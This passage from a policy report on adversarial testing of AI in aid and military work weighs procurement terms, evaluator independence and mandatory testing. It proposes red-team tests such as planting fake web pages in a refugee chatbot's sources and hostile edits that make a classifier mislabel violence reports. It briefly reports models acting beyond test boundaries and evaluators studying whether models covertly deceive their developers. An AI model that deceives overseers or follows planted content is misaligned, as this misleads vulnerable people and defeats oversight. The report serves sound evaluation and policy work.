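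The framework could require every Tier 3 project to write a threat model, make a stated number of attempts to defeat the system and report the results, without prescribing the method. Organisations would choose the attacks themselves, but a written statement of good intentions would no longer be enough to pass the third gate. A single compulsory test would suit the framework badly, because it covers everything from drafting grant applications to routing aid convoys. If that test were demanding, it might also lead small organisations to abandon the framework.

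### Who signs, and what they publish

The team that builds a system should not also approve it. McElhinney and colleagues suggest giving this job to an existing group, such as a risk committee, which need not specialise in AI. At the third gate, the technical and programme leads record their formal approval, and the named senior owner takes responsibility for the system in use. In an organisation with one technical employee, the technical lead will almost certainly have worked on the project, so approval will be independent of the building team only if the committee asks hard questions of its own.

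Under the framework, Tier 2 and Tier 3 systems may require an independent review before deployment, but the companion volume requires independent verification for Tier 3 systems in use. For now, organisations approve and monitor their own systems, and the second phase is meant to add an independent auditor.

Before deployment, the organisation completes a "Transparency Card", a running record of its decisions, and publishes parts of it, including the system's known limitations. Publication helps the people affected, who may not otherwise know that software played a part in a decision about them, but it could also help a manipulator. If the border-region agency published that its software often mislabels Hausa reports that quote army spokesmen, the press office would know how to get reports mislabelled. The agency can instead publish that the system is less reliable in Hausa and keep the phrases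 that caused errors in a restricted annex. The companion volume raises the question of how to release such findings safely but leaves the answer to the organisation.

### When communities can stop a deployment

An organisation should not deploy a Tier 3 system unless it can co-design the system with the people affected. McElhinney and colleagues distinguish co-design, in which those people have real influence over whether a system is built and how it works, from consultation, in which designers listen and then decide.

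For their participation to be more than a formality, community representatives must have the information they need about the system's performance and limits, and the power to trigger a review and to require the organisation to pause or stop the system. The organisation should pay them for their time and, before launch, tell everyone affected what the system does and how to challenge it. The requirements for Tier 2 systems are lighter, but to pass the design gate these systems still need documented evidence that affected people shaped the design.

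Few organisations work this way now. In December 2024 the SAFE AI team consulted refugees in Kakuma, a large camp in Kenya, and found that organisations had sometimes ignored the views they collected. Even that consultation depended on relationships that FilmAid Kenya had built in the camp over years. An agency that arrives after a sudden displacement will have no such relationships, and on a strict reading it could not deploy a Tier 3 system until it had built them.

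Others could also exploit the representatives' power to stop a system. An armed group that disliked the agency's map of attacks, for example, could threaten the representatives until they demanded its removal. The companion volume covers the danger to participants and recommends protections such as letting people give feedback under a pseudonym. An agency in a conflict zone should include such pressure in its threat model, but it should not treat every objection as suspect, since most people who object to being assessed by software will have ordinary reasons.

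### AI that arrives in a software update

All these gates depend on someone deciding to adopt an AI system. Coppi (2026) conducted 70 interviews with people in and around the humanitarian sector for *Reinventing Humanitarian Aid Procurement for the Age of AI*, a report for the digital rights organisation Access Now. The report found that organisations often make no such decision, because AI mostly enters through updates and add-ons to products they already own.

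The report distinguishes tools that people knowingly use as AI, such as chatbots, from AI features inside data and information systems, which users may not notice. A third group runs in the cloud services behind an organisation's software, where staff never see it. An agency could carefully approve its violence classifier and then lose control of the results because its survey software had started translating answers automatically. The change would not have gone through procurement review, because the agency had not bought anything.

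Coppi blames a purchasing process that selects products on price and treats digital products as fixed. The proposed remedy is for departments to share procurement as a continuing task that tracks how products change. In the meantime, aid organisations should treat any outside digital system as if it might contain AI, especially if they can't inspect it. Doing this for every spreadsheet and calendar would overwhelm a small charity, but it is more manageable for the few systems that supply data to decisions about people's safety. An agency can reasonably ask the suppliers of those systems what changed in each update.

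Coppi thinks the best way for organisations to reduce risk is to develop their own software on open-source foundations with trusted suppliers, but accepts that most can't afford to do so in the near future. An agency that runs its own copy of an open model can also keep the tested version for as long as it likes, so its test results stay valid for longer. However, a manipulator can practise attacks on the same model.

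### The contract terms that matter for testing

McElhinney and colleagues turn similar concerns into contract terms. Their minimum list for AI contracts includes:

- a plain description of what the system does and whom it affects
- clear ownership of data and outputs
- liability for errors that harm affected people
- a way for people to opt out, where technically feasible
- notice of material changes to the model or its training data
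- a right to audit the system during the contract and afterwards
- the right to leave with usable data and documentation
- penalties for serious breaches

If a supplier refuses these terms, the organisation should not buy the system. For high-risk systems, the contract should also let the organisation pause or postpone an update until it has assessed the effects. This gives evaluators time to rerun a fixed test set before staff use the new version on real cases.

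The companion volume's procurement guide includes a shorter version of the list that omits the notice of changes and the right to audit, although both appear elsewhere in the guide. A purchasing officer who copied only the shorter list would miss the two terms that a tester needs most.

Even the full list doesn't clearly permit adversarial testing. The audit right covers documents, the origins of training data, logs and performance records. AI suppliers' standard terms of use often forbid attempts to get round a model's safeguards, so an evaluator who tested a model with hidden instructions could breach them. The contract should therefore require the supplier to provide a copy of the system and allow the organisation or its chosen tester to attack it.

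### A refugee assistant under these rules

The International Rescue Committee tested its own Signpost assistants in pilots, and roughly 75% of their answers met its quality standards. Having a person review each answer was the right response to that result. Out of 1,000 answers, about 250 would have fallen short, and a reviewer who caught nine in ten of those would have missed about 25.

If quality had not improved since the pilots, all 250 poor answers would reach users where the assistants now answer the public directly. The decision to remove the reviewer therefore needs its own test, using the current version in its users' languages.

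The pilots came before SAFE AI, which would put such an assistant in Tier 3. The companion volume recommends that a human expert evaluate the output of these tools, that chatbots handle only low-risk topics such as office hours, and that people with more sensitive questions receive fixed text an expert has checked. Many of the questions Signpost receives are more sensitive than office hours, and a wrong answer can make someone miss an appointment or send them to the wrong office.

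Fixed text is also hard to manipulate, because a planted web page can't change it. But it helps fewer people, because someone with an unusual problem gets a general page or waits for a member of staff. When staff are scarce, that wait may do more harm than an imperfect answer.

Evaluators would test how the assistant responds to deception by adding a page with a fake registration address to a sealed copy of its sources, then counting how many answers repeated the address. As a control, they would ask the same questions without the page. They would also pose as someone searching for a relative who had fled to a shelter, to see whether the assistant revealed the shelter's location. These tests are easier to score than general helpfulness because each has an obvious wrong answer.

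### Making a test binding without a statute

National law rarely applies, so a testing rule would need another source of authority. Four are available, and some would cost a small local organisation much more than others. The SAFE AI companion volume cites a May 2025 estimate that one thorough outside assessment costs £100,000 to £150,000 and takes six weeks.

**Donor conditions** have the most force, because an organisation that refuses them loses the money. SAFE AI identifies five points at which a donor can ask for evidence, from the proposal to the monitoring of a live system, and recognises that a donor may sometimes have to insist on shutting a system down. It says donors should match their demands to the risk of the system rather than the size of the grant. This is sensible for the people affected, but it is hard on a local group with a £20,000 grant and a Tier 3 chatbot, which would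 face the same demands as a large agency. If the donor pays for the test, the group mainly has to provide staff time. If the donor doesn't pay, the group will have to give up the chatbot or hide it from the donor.

Donor conditions also miss a good deal of local work. Small organisations receive much of their money through pooled funds or larger agencies, which currently attach no AI conditions to it. These intermediaries would have to pass on any AI condition in the original grant, along with a budget for meeting it.

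**Shared procurement terms** would cost the least. A local organisation could copy clauses a network had already drafted, and might need only a few days of staff time and some legal advice. But it would have little bargaining power, especially if it relies on a free licence from a large technology company. If it treats a refusal as final, as SAFE AI recommends, it may be left without a supplier. McElhinney and colleagues suggest that organisations jointly press large suppliers. Even if that secures a right to audit, an organisation that can't pay an auditor would gain little from it.

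**Certification** would let a buyer rely on a test that someone else had paid for. Sphere, which publishes minimum standards for humanitarian aid, and Nesta, a British innovation charity, have explored such a safety label for AI tools. Buyers do not routinely ask for it. The supplier checklist in SAFE AI's companion volume gives the international AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's risk framework as examples, but no humanitarian label. Certification to the ISO standard shows that a company has a system for managing AI, not that a particular product withstands manipulation.

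A humanitarian label might only slightly raise the price a local organisation pays for an AI product. But a local organisation that had built its own tool might have to pay for the full assessment, and a costly label could push it towards products from large foreign companies. Even an organisation that bought a certified product would still need to run a smaller test of its own, covering its local sources, languages and reviewers.

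A shared test service would spread the cost. If ten organisations used the same underlying software, a joint assessment at the price above would cost each of them £10,000 to £15,000. For its second phase, SAFE AI has promised free independent checks to organisations in poorer regions, but it is still discussing that phase with donors and partners. The UN's computing centre already offers UN agencies a protected space for testing AI, but local charities can't rely on it because it is designed for the UN.

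A free service would still need local knowledge. In the border-region example, each of the three coders had to label 1,560 versions of reports. At two minutes per version, this takes 52 hours per coder, or 156 hours in all. The work can't be moved to a laboratory in London because it depends on people who know the region.

| Means | Why organisations would comply | Main gap | Cost to a small local organisation |
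|---|---|---|---|
| Donor conditions | They would lose the grant | Pooled and passed-on funds | Staff time if the donor pays; otherwise up to £150,000 |
| Shared contract terms | The supplier would be in breach | Free tools and weak bargaining power | A few days' work, and possibly the loss of a supplier |
| Certification | Buyers would avoid tools without it | Local languages and later changes | Little for a buyer; perhaps a full assessment for a developer |
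| Common test service | Donors or networks would have to require its use | Not yet available | No fee as planned, but perhaps 150 hours of coding |

A donor that wanted to act now could combine the first and last of these. It could require adversarial tests only for Tier 3 systems, pay for the coders' time in the grant, and fund one outside assessment service instead of ten separate contracts. Large agencies that run their own tests could contribute attacks that had worked on shared software, so that local organisations would not have to find the same weaknesses at their own expense.

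## Who should run the tests

An independent evaluator is one who did not build the system, does not gain from its approval, and can report an unwelcome result. Few testers fit that description completely. A charity that tests its own classifier did not build the language model inside it, but wants the classifier to work. An outside specialist may have no stake in the tool but need the developer's permission to publish. Independence is easier to judge when split into five questions that an assessor can answer from a contract, a budget or a law.

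### Five questions about independence

Who pays the tester matters most when the organisation under test can pick a friendlier one next time. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to hire the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors reported 7% of factories over the limit for soot and dust, when the true figure was 59%. The researchers then assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors under these rules were 80% less likely to pass a factory that should have failed. The experiment changed all three conditions together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from pay.

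Whoever sets the attack budget can make the same system look strong or weak, as the border-region results for one draft and for 20 drafts showed.

A tester's access limits what it can check. For example, a tester that can only send queries can't search the training data for a backdoor. The tester should publish a list of the access it asked for and did not get.

**Who can delay or censor the report?** Delaying it until after staff have begun to rely on the system can do as much damage as censoring it.

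A tester who can stop deployment must also decide how much worse a missed attack is than a false allegation, and that decision belongs to the organisation's leaders. But testing may change nothing if nobody has to read the findings.

The table shows how five possible testers usually stand on these points and on competence.

| Tester | Money | Choice of tests | Access | Who can censor | Power to stop use | Main competence |
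|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own | Its own | The whole model, little of the local setting | The developer | Can withdraw the product | Attack methods and repairs |
| Organisation using the system | Its own or a donor's | Its own | The whole chain, but often only queries to the model | The organisation | Yes | The decision and the reviewers |
| Government test body | Taxes, through ministers | Its own, within its mandate | By law or agreement | Ministers, usually on security grounds | Only if a law grants it | Measurement |
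| Private or non-profit evaluator | Donors or clients | Negotiated | Whatever the developer grants | Often the developer | No | Attack methods |
| People from the affected area | Someone else's | Seldom theirs | Whatever the organisation shows them | The organisation | Sometimes a right to demand a pause | Local language and tactics |

### Developers and users as their own testers

A developer can inspect the training data, search the model's internal numbers for weaknesses and repair what it finds the same day. It can also run some tests that hardly anyone else can. Before releasing its free gpt-oss models, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous they could become if someone retrained them for harm. Few outsiders had the equipment to test this, so OpenAI ran the experiments itself and asked outside experts to criticise its methods. It published which of their recommendations it had adopted and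 why it had rejected the others, as OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes.

Such a review checks the developer's reasoning at a fraction of the cost of a second test. But the developer still chooses the attacks, and developers tend to choose ones their product survives, as in the study of 12 defences mentioned earlier.

Only the organisation that uses a system can test the full chain of sources, translation, software and tired reviewers, and only it knows which error would send staff to the wrong village. Such organisations can also be honest about tools they hope to keep, as the Home Office and the International Rescue Committee were when they published unflattering results from their own pilots. But the Home Office's evaluation did not cover manipulation, and no outsider could add it. Sign-off by a separate committee, which SAFE AI recommends,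 helps only if someone on the committee knows which test is missing.

### Government testers

On paper, a government test body can have the strongest independence, because a law can guarantee its access and its right to report. The Pentagon's operational test office, which Congress created in 1983, has both. The president appoints its director, who reports to Congress as well as to the defence secretary. The director approves the plans for operational tests of major weapons, and the law largely keeps the manufacturer's staff out of those tests. A major weapon can't go into full production until the director has reported the results to Congress, but the director can't veto production.

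The office's staff and funding are much less secure. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink from about 94 people to 46, made up of 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. In his memorandum, Hegseth called the lost functions redundant and estimated savings of more than $300 million a year. The Arms Control Association reported that the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Meanwhile, the Senate committee's draft would have made the office responsible for showing that autonomous weapons and military AI work against adaptive adversaries.

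A small office could do some of this, because the armed services' own test units run most of the trials while the office checks their plans and results. But testing a targeting tool against an opponent who adapts takes people who can build decoys, attack image classifiers and repeat the work after every software update. With half the staff and a third of the budget it used to have, the office would probably have to pick a few systems and rely on the services' own findings for the rest. The defence secretary, whose programmes the office examines, also decides how many staff it has.

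NIST is more independent of the systems it would test, since it neither sells nor fields them. In July 2026 it announced a platform, the AI Technology Evaluation. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that it will use exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas. Test data should be kept private mainly because language models learn from public web pages. Once the questions and answers are online, a model may score well because it has memorised them, whether or not its developer intended this. NIST has long tested face recognition in a similar way, by running companies' software on photographs they have not seen and publishing the results under each company's name.

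Keeping the test data private also prevents a press office from obtaining manipulations that worked. A test body can help outsiders judge whether the secret questions are fair by publishing its method and some retired questions, and by letting a second team inspect the rest. Even a fair test would assess only the model, not the whole process in which the border-region agency uses it.

Government teams can also find flaws that a developer missed. CAISI, NIST's AI centre, found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for its user. It showed that an attack could get past the product's protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed both vulnerabilities within one business day, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The same account reports that Britain's AI Security Institute tried weekly to defeat safeguards against biological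 misuse, with access to tools that the public does not have. This is good evidence that both teams are competent, although OpenAI cooperated with them.

In the border region, a national test body would belong to the same state as the army press office, so the agency would need a test body from another country or one that several donors fund.

### Outsiders inside the AI companies

Private and non-profit evaluators can offer specialist skill without a stake in the sale. In autumn 2026 two AI companies gave such evaluators places inside their offices. The evaluators were studying questions such as whether models deceive their developers. Humanitarian testing is very different work, but a humanitarian tester would have to negotiate over the same contract clauses.

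Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced on 15 October that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company shows evaluators some information about its safety work instead of publishing it, because the information could help malicious people or competitors. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), METR's six staff received company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic cannot veto their reports.

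A report of 5 November shows how a right to redact can work in practice. METR had studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, including about fifteen interviews, and METR accepted free use of the models but no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this and lists the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. This is far better than leaving the gaps undisclosed, because readers can see how much they are taking on trust, but they still can't check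 the conclusion.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lets them publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The details differ, as appears from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the statements that Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes:

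| Assessor | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI may redact evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; it will publish some of them |
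| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type | The agreement fixes the run, and METR sets the priorities within it |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks, unpaid; OpenAI approves the staff and may redact non-public information |

Some of these terms would suit a humanitarian contract well. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access and will report publicly what it requested and what OpenAI refused. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the unredacted findings, so at least one group outside management can compare them with the redacted version. Other terms are more restrictive. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can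 at least report when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

The terms for outside testers were tighter a year earlier. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, testers needed written approval before publishing anything, and their results on unreleased models were the company's confidential information. OpenAI offered to pay all of them, and the payment never depended on the results.

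Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI made the agreements voluntarily, but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Transluce confirms that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI. That description seems fair, since OpenAI will be the main user of the findings.

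Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its research centre hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors get their powers from the law.

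Gyges is right about authority, and the same point applies to OpenAI's four assessors. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) itself warns that such work may achieve little if the findings don't influence the developer's decisions. The social ties seem less damaging. METR is funded by donations and has a policy of disclosing conflicts it can't remove, and people with the necessary skills often know people at the companies. The ties are still a good reason to bring in a second evaluator from outside that social circle.

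Outside testers can also cause problems. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that models had acted beyond the intended boundaries of tests run by two outside partners. METR (2026) described two security near-misses. In March attackers stole a key that gave paid access to public models, and in May others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. An evaluator working for the border-region agency would hold a list of phrases that keep massacres off a map, so the agency should ask who can read that list. METR (2026) reports that only the researchers directly involved know about unreleased models, which they discuss under codenames.

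### People from the affected area

Residents of the border region know things that evaluators in a laboratory can't look up, such as which radio station reads out the army's statements unedited and which rumour would send a frightened family to the wrong place. McElhinney and colleagues make involving affected communities a principle of SAFE AI because, they argue, these communities know things about a system's behaviour that internal testing does not reveal. Residents also have the strongest reason to look hard for failures, because they live with the results.

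They are rarely neutral, however. A coder whose brother is in the army may read a report differently from one whose cousin was shot. Evaluators can partly offset this by recruiting coders from several communities. Personal danger is harder to manage. Someone who becomes known for writing imitation army statements could face arrest, so the agency must keep the writers' names out of both its records and the published report.

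Residents are most useful as paid writers and coders, with a say in which errors count most. Asking them only to comment on finished results wastes most of what they know. They can't inspect a model's training data, and they shouldn't have to run the project. The developer can do the work that needs access to the model's internals, and the agency can test its own sources and reviewers. An outside evaluator should approve the plan before anyone sees results, keep part of the test set secret and publish the findings.

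### A targeting system with secret results

Suppose a defence ministry buys software that finds military lorries in drone images, and a sheet painted with a particular pattern hides the lorry in 30 of 100 trials. Publishing the pattern would give it to the enemy. If the ministry publishes nothing, everyone else must take its word for how reliable the software is.

| Arrangement | Who sees the full results | Main weakness |
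|---|---|---|
| Tests by the team buying the software | That team and its superiors | They want it approved |
| A separate test office in the ministry | The minister, and legislators if the law requires it | The minister controls its staff |
| Cleared outside testers | The ministry, and legislators if the law requires it | The ministry may control the clearances |
| A public summary | Nobody outside, but everyone sees the main finding | Readers can't check it |

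Cleared outside testers are people from universities, companies or non-profits whom the government has vetted to handle secrets. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit, has long done such work for the Pentagon's test office. These testers can have careers that don't depend on a single weapon. But a ministry that decides who gets a clearance can keep out a critic, just as OpenAI could refuse one of Transluce's staff. A separate security agency could decide on clearances instead and report every refusal to a legislative committee.

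The testers should write the public summary, because the ministry would be tempted to make the results look better. The summary could name the testers and state how many trials they ran, whether the software met the limit set beforehand, and whether the ministry is using it anyway. It would leave out the camouflage pattern and probably the 30% figure. An enemy would learn only that some camouflage works, which it would already have assumed.

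METR has experience writing both confidential and public reports. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it gave each participating company a private report, then published a shared one that included non-public information only with the companies' approval. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it read the unredacted version and assessed the scope of the redactions and the reasons for them. A tester with security clearance could review the ministry's summary in the same way and state whether the omitted material would change a reader's conclusions.

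Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on experts' opaque judgement. Cotra is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, which there is no settled way to measure. The lorry trials are an easier case, because the software either found a lorry or missed it, and a second cleared team can repeat the trials and compare the counts. Deciding whether a 30% miss rate is acceptable still takes judgement, and legislators should see the reasons for the decision.

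The most workable arrangement combines security-cleared testers from outside the buying team, a full report to a legislative committee and a summary in the testers' own words. Unless a body like that committee reads the results, secrecy soon erodes trust in the government. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, August 2026) reported that lawmakers were attacking the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy while the administration worked with companies on secret safety measures.

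### A small agency and an unhelpful supplier

Suppose a charity with a dozen staff uses a commercial language model to label reports of violence. The charity can't pay for an outside assessment, and the supplier doesn't answer its emails.

Evaluators don't always need the supplier's help. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists three assessments of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen that METR carried out without the companies' involvement. A shared test service for aid organisations could do the same for the few models its members use most, downloading the free ones and buying ordinary access to the rest. Where a supplier's terms forbid attacks on its safeguards, a service representing fifty organisations has a better chance of getting permission than a single charity.

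The service should publish a summary for each model, giving the version, the date and the failure rate in each language, and keep the wording that made the model fail in an annex for members. Publication is also the best way to get the supplier to act. A large company can ignore one small customer, but it may not like a public table showing that its model misses a third of the attacks reported in Hausa. The summary would also help charities that never joined the service.

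A shared framework without such a service would help much less. McElhinney and colleagues want to spread responsibility, so that after a failure people ask an agency whether it followed the standard instead of why it used AI at all. That is fair to a charity that could not have measured the risk alone, but it helps the people in the village only if the standard requires somebody to have run the test.

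The service can't test the charity's own sources and translation, but the charity can do so with a small local test. If 59 hostile edits to 59 separate reports change no labels, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is just under 5%. At the rates in the border-region example, the charity would need to start with about 100 Hausa reports to get 59 that the coders agree on and the software labels correctly. Three coders would each spend about ten hours on them. A test this size is better at rejecting a bad system than at approving a good one. Software as weak as the agency's first version, which changed its label after 24% of hostile edits, would fail on about 14 of the 59.

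If even that is too much, the charity can let the model decide less, using it only to put reports in reading order while a person labels each one from the original source. Someone manipulating the model could then push a report to the bottom of the pile but could not change its label, so the charity would have to make sure that someone reads every report.

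## Whether testing should be a condition of deployment

A shared test service would let a small charity test its software, but the charity could still decide not to bother. Under a mandate, it could not use the software until somebody had tested it. The case for such a rule rests on five premises:

1. The outputs of these systems change decisions about people's safety.
2. Testing before use finds enough of the failures that matter.
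3. Without compulsion, organisations will not do the testing.
4. The harm that testing prevents is greater than the cost of delay.
5. Allowing a system after testing is better than refusing to use it.

The rule needs all five. If the third were false, for example, a law would only add paperwork to tests that organisations already run.

### The outputs change decisions

Manipulating the software can do harm, and testing it can protect people, only if it influences those who formally make the decisions. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) gives two military examples of people deferring to a machine. In 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The batteries ran in a largely automatic mode, and their operators had learned to trust the output unconditionally. A Pentagon advisory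 panel later concluded that the crews could not challenge the sensor data once conditions no longer matched the system's assumptions.

The second example is Lavender, an Israeli system that flagged about 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, according to an investigation by +972 Magazine. Officers put its error rate at 10%, which would mean it wrongly flagged about 3,700 people, and reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each decision to kill. The Israeli military disputes parts of this account.

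Both cases suggest that people acted on wrong output, but they don't show how often people would have made the same mistakes without it. Kane and Chaudhry call automation bias well documented but don't describe an experiment that measured it. In the two planted-error experiments described earlier, on doctors' notes and teaching videos, people missed more than half of the errors. This is good evidence that people check output poorly, though neither experiment involved life-and-death decisions.

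The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows how fast such decisions can now come. American staff used Palantir's Maven Smart System. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that this software combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, then suggests which unit should strike a target and with what weapons. Kane and Chaudhry report that Central Command, the regional headquarters, used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

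American doctrine calls for positive identification of each target, an estimate of civilian harm and a legal review before a commander approves a strike. If these steps take one hour of staff time per target, a thousand targets a day would need about 42 people on duty around the clock. A large headquarters can manage that, so the pace alone doesn't prove that anyone skipped the checks. But intelligence officials have committed to a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour with Maven. The same checks would need 1,000 people on duty around the clock, and it seems very unlikely that anyone plans to employ that many.

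An organisation that buys software to save its staff's time can't easily argue that the software has no influence on them. The best argument that it has none is that officials must look at the evidence themselves, as the British minister said of the asylum summaries. But the summaries save time, and caseworkers probably used to spend at least some of that time reading or checking.

However, Kane and Chaudhry also warn that operators bypass systems they don't trust. Since people may trust one system too much and another too little, an agency should measure how much its own system influences decisions. The border-region agency could give half of its protection officers the map with the software's labels and the other half only the original reports, then compare where they send staff. If the two groups make the same choices even when the labels are wrong, the software needs much less testing.

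### Testing before use finds enough of the failures that matter

A strike on the first morning of the Iran war is the hardest case for this premise. At least two missiles hit an elementary school and a neighbouring pharmacy in the town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian deaths, counts at least 157 people killed, the vast majority of them children. The New York Times (2026) reported that by March a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible.

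By September, Pentagon investigators had attributed the strike on an Iranian primary school to flawed intelligence, outdated images and over-reliance on AI, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press coverage. None of the reports described here attributes the strike to manipulation. The site had been a military facility years earlier, but commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst recorded the change in 2019, but in a system with no link to the main military intelligence database. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about targets. Palantir's spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence.

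How much the software is to blame is still disputed. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* pointed out that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision. These accounts could all be true. In July, members of Congress demanded the findings of the Pentagon's inquiry (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not published them in late October.

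The Minab strike therefore supports a strong objection to mandatory adversarial testing. A red team could have spent months on camouflage, decoys and planted documents without finding that a target record was years out of date. Other spending might have done more good. The previous administration had hired about 166 people across the department to reduce civilian harm, and Lawfare argues that the strike was the kind of mistake their work was meant to prevent.

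A test of the whole system might have done better. Evaluators could have planted records of former military sites in a sealed copy of the database, put contradicting notes where the analyst's note was, and counted how many of the sites staff approved for attack. If Maven did not check the age of its data, even a simpler test would have shown staff that. These tests are easy to propose in hindsight, and a test can't force anyone to connect two databases. But the exercise needs no unusual skill, and an enemy could also exploit the weakness by quietly leaving a base and letting civilians move in, which could lead its opponent to bomb a school.

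Fixing an AI system can create new ways to manipulate it. After the Minab strike, some targeting experts suggested automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps and referring anomalies to a person, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. This check might well have caught the error. But it would also give an opposing army a reason to get its barracks labelled as a school, so the check would need its own adversarial test.

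Ordinary software provides better evidence for testing. After a computer worm spread through its products in 2001, Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months to fix known security bugs, then made security work a routine part of development before release. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, report that Windows Vista had 45% fewer reported vulnerabilities than Windows XP, and SQL Server 2005 had 91% fewer than SQL Server 2000. The authors worked at Microsoft, and the comparison can't separate the security work from other changes between versions. Still, reductions this large make it likely that checking before release prevents some failures from reaching users.

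Tests have also found important weaknesses in Maven. In evaluations by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, it identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts. These results date from 2024 and may no longer describe the system. Air Force Times adds that Maven's rate fell below 30% in adverse conditions such as bad weather. It also quotes a Ukrainian, Matviyuk, as saying that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because "they are all still camouflaged". A test on clear images of uncovered vehicles would miss this problem.

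The premise is therefore true of only some tests. Red teaming misses many failures even when skilled people do it (see the section on test methods). A mandate that covered only deliberate attacks on the model would also have missed everything that investigators are reported to have found in Minab. The required test should include old records, contradictory records and the staff who read them, since these can cause harm even when nobody is trying to deceive anyone.

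### Without compulsion, organisations will not test

Supporters of a mandate are likely to cite Siva Kumar and colleagues, who interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations, four of them government bodies. Only six organisations were ready to assign staff to the problem of attacks on machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a clear answer about their tools, 22 lacked the right ones to protect their systems. Some expected the company that sold them a model to have dealt with the problem already.

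These interviews took place before chatbots made hidden instructions a familiar risk, so the numbers may be better now. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) still takes the survey as a starting point, and cites another study of 72 participants that attributed low awareness to developers putting functionality first. Most of the 28 organisations in the original survey worked in fields such as banking, healthcare and security, where one would expect more caution than in a charity with a dozen staff.

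But low investment may be sensible. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, a 2025 conference paper, Raff, Benaroch and Farris cite the same survey and argue that most companies have no immediate need for robust models. Training a robust model can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as training a normal one, and the robust model is usually less accurate on ordinary data. Most companies face few adversarial attacks, and attackers can often use easier methods. Raff and colleagues recommend fixing ordinary security and the surrounding process first.

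Raff and colleagues describe how fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past face recognition at a Chinese government tax office and obtained $77 million. The researchers suggest that the office should have registered people in person and given each one a cryptographic key. An aid agency that uses face recognition to pay families might protect them better by handing out cards than by commissioning a sophisticated test.

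They support their advice with a simple model. Let A be the accuracy of the normal model, p the share of its inputs that come from attackers, and z the accuracy lost by making it robust. If every error costs the same and training costs nothing extra, the two models break even when

z = A × p

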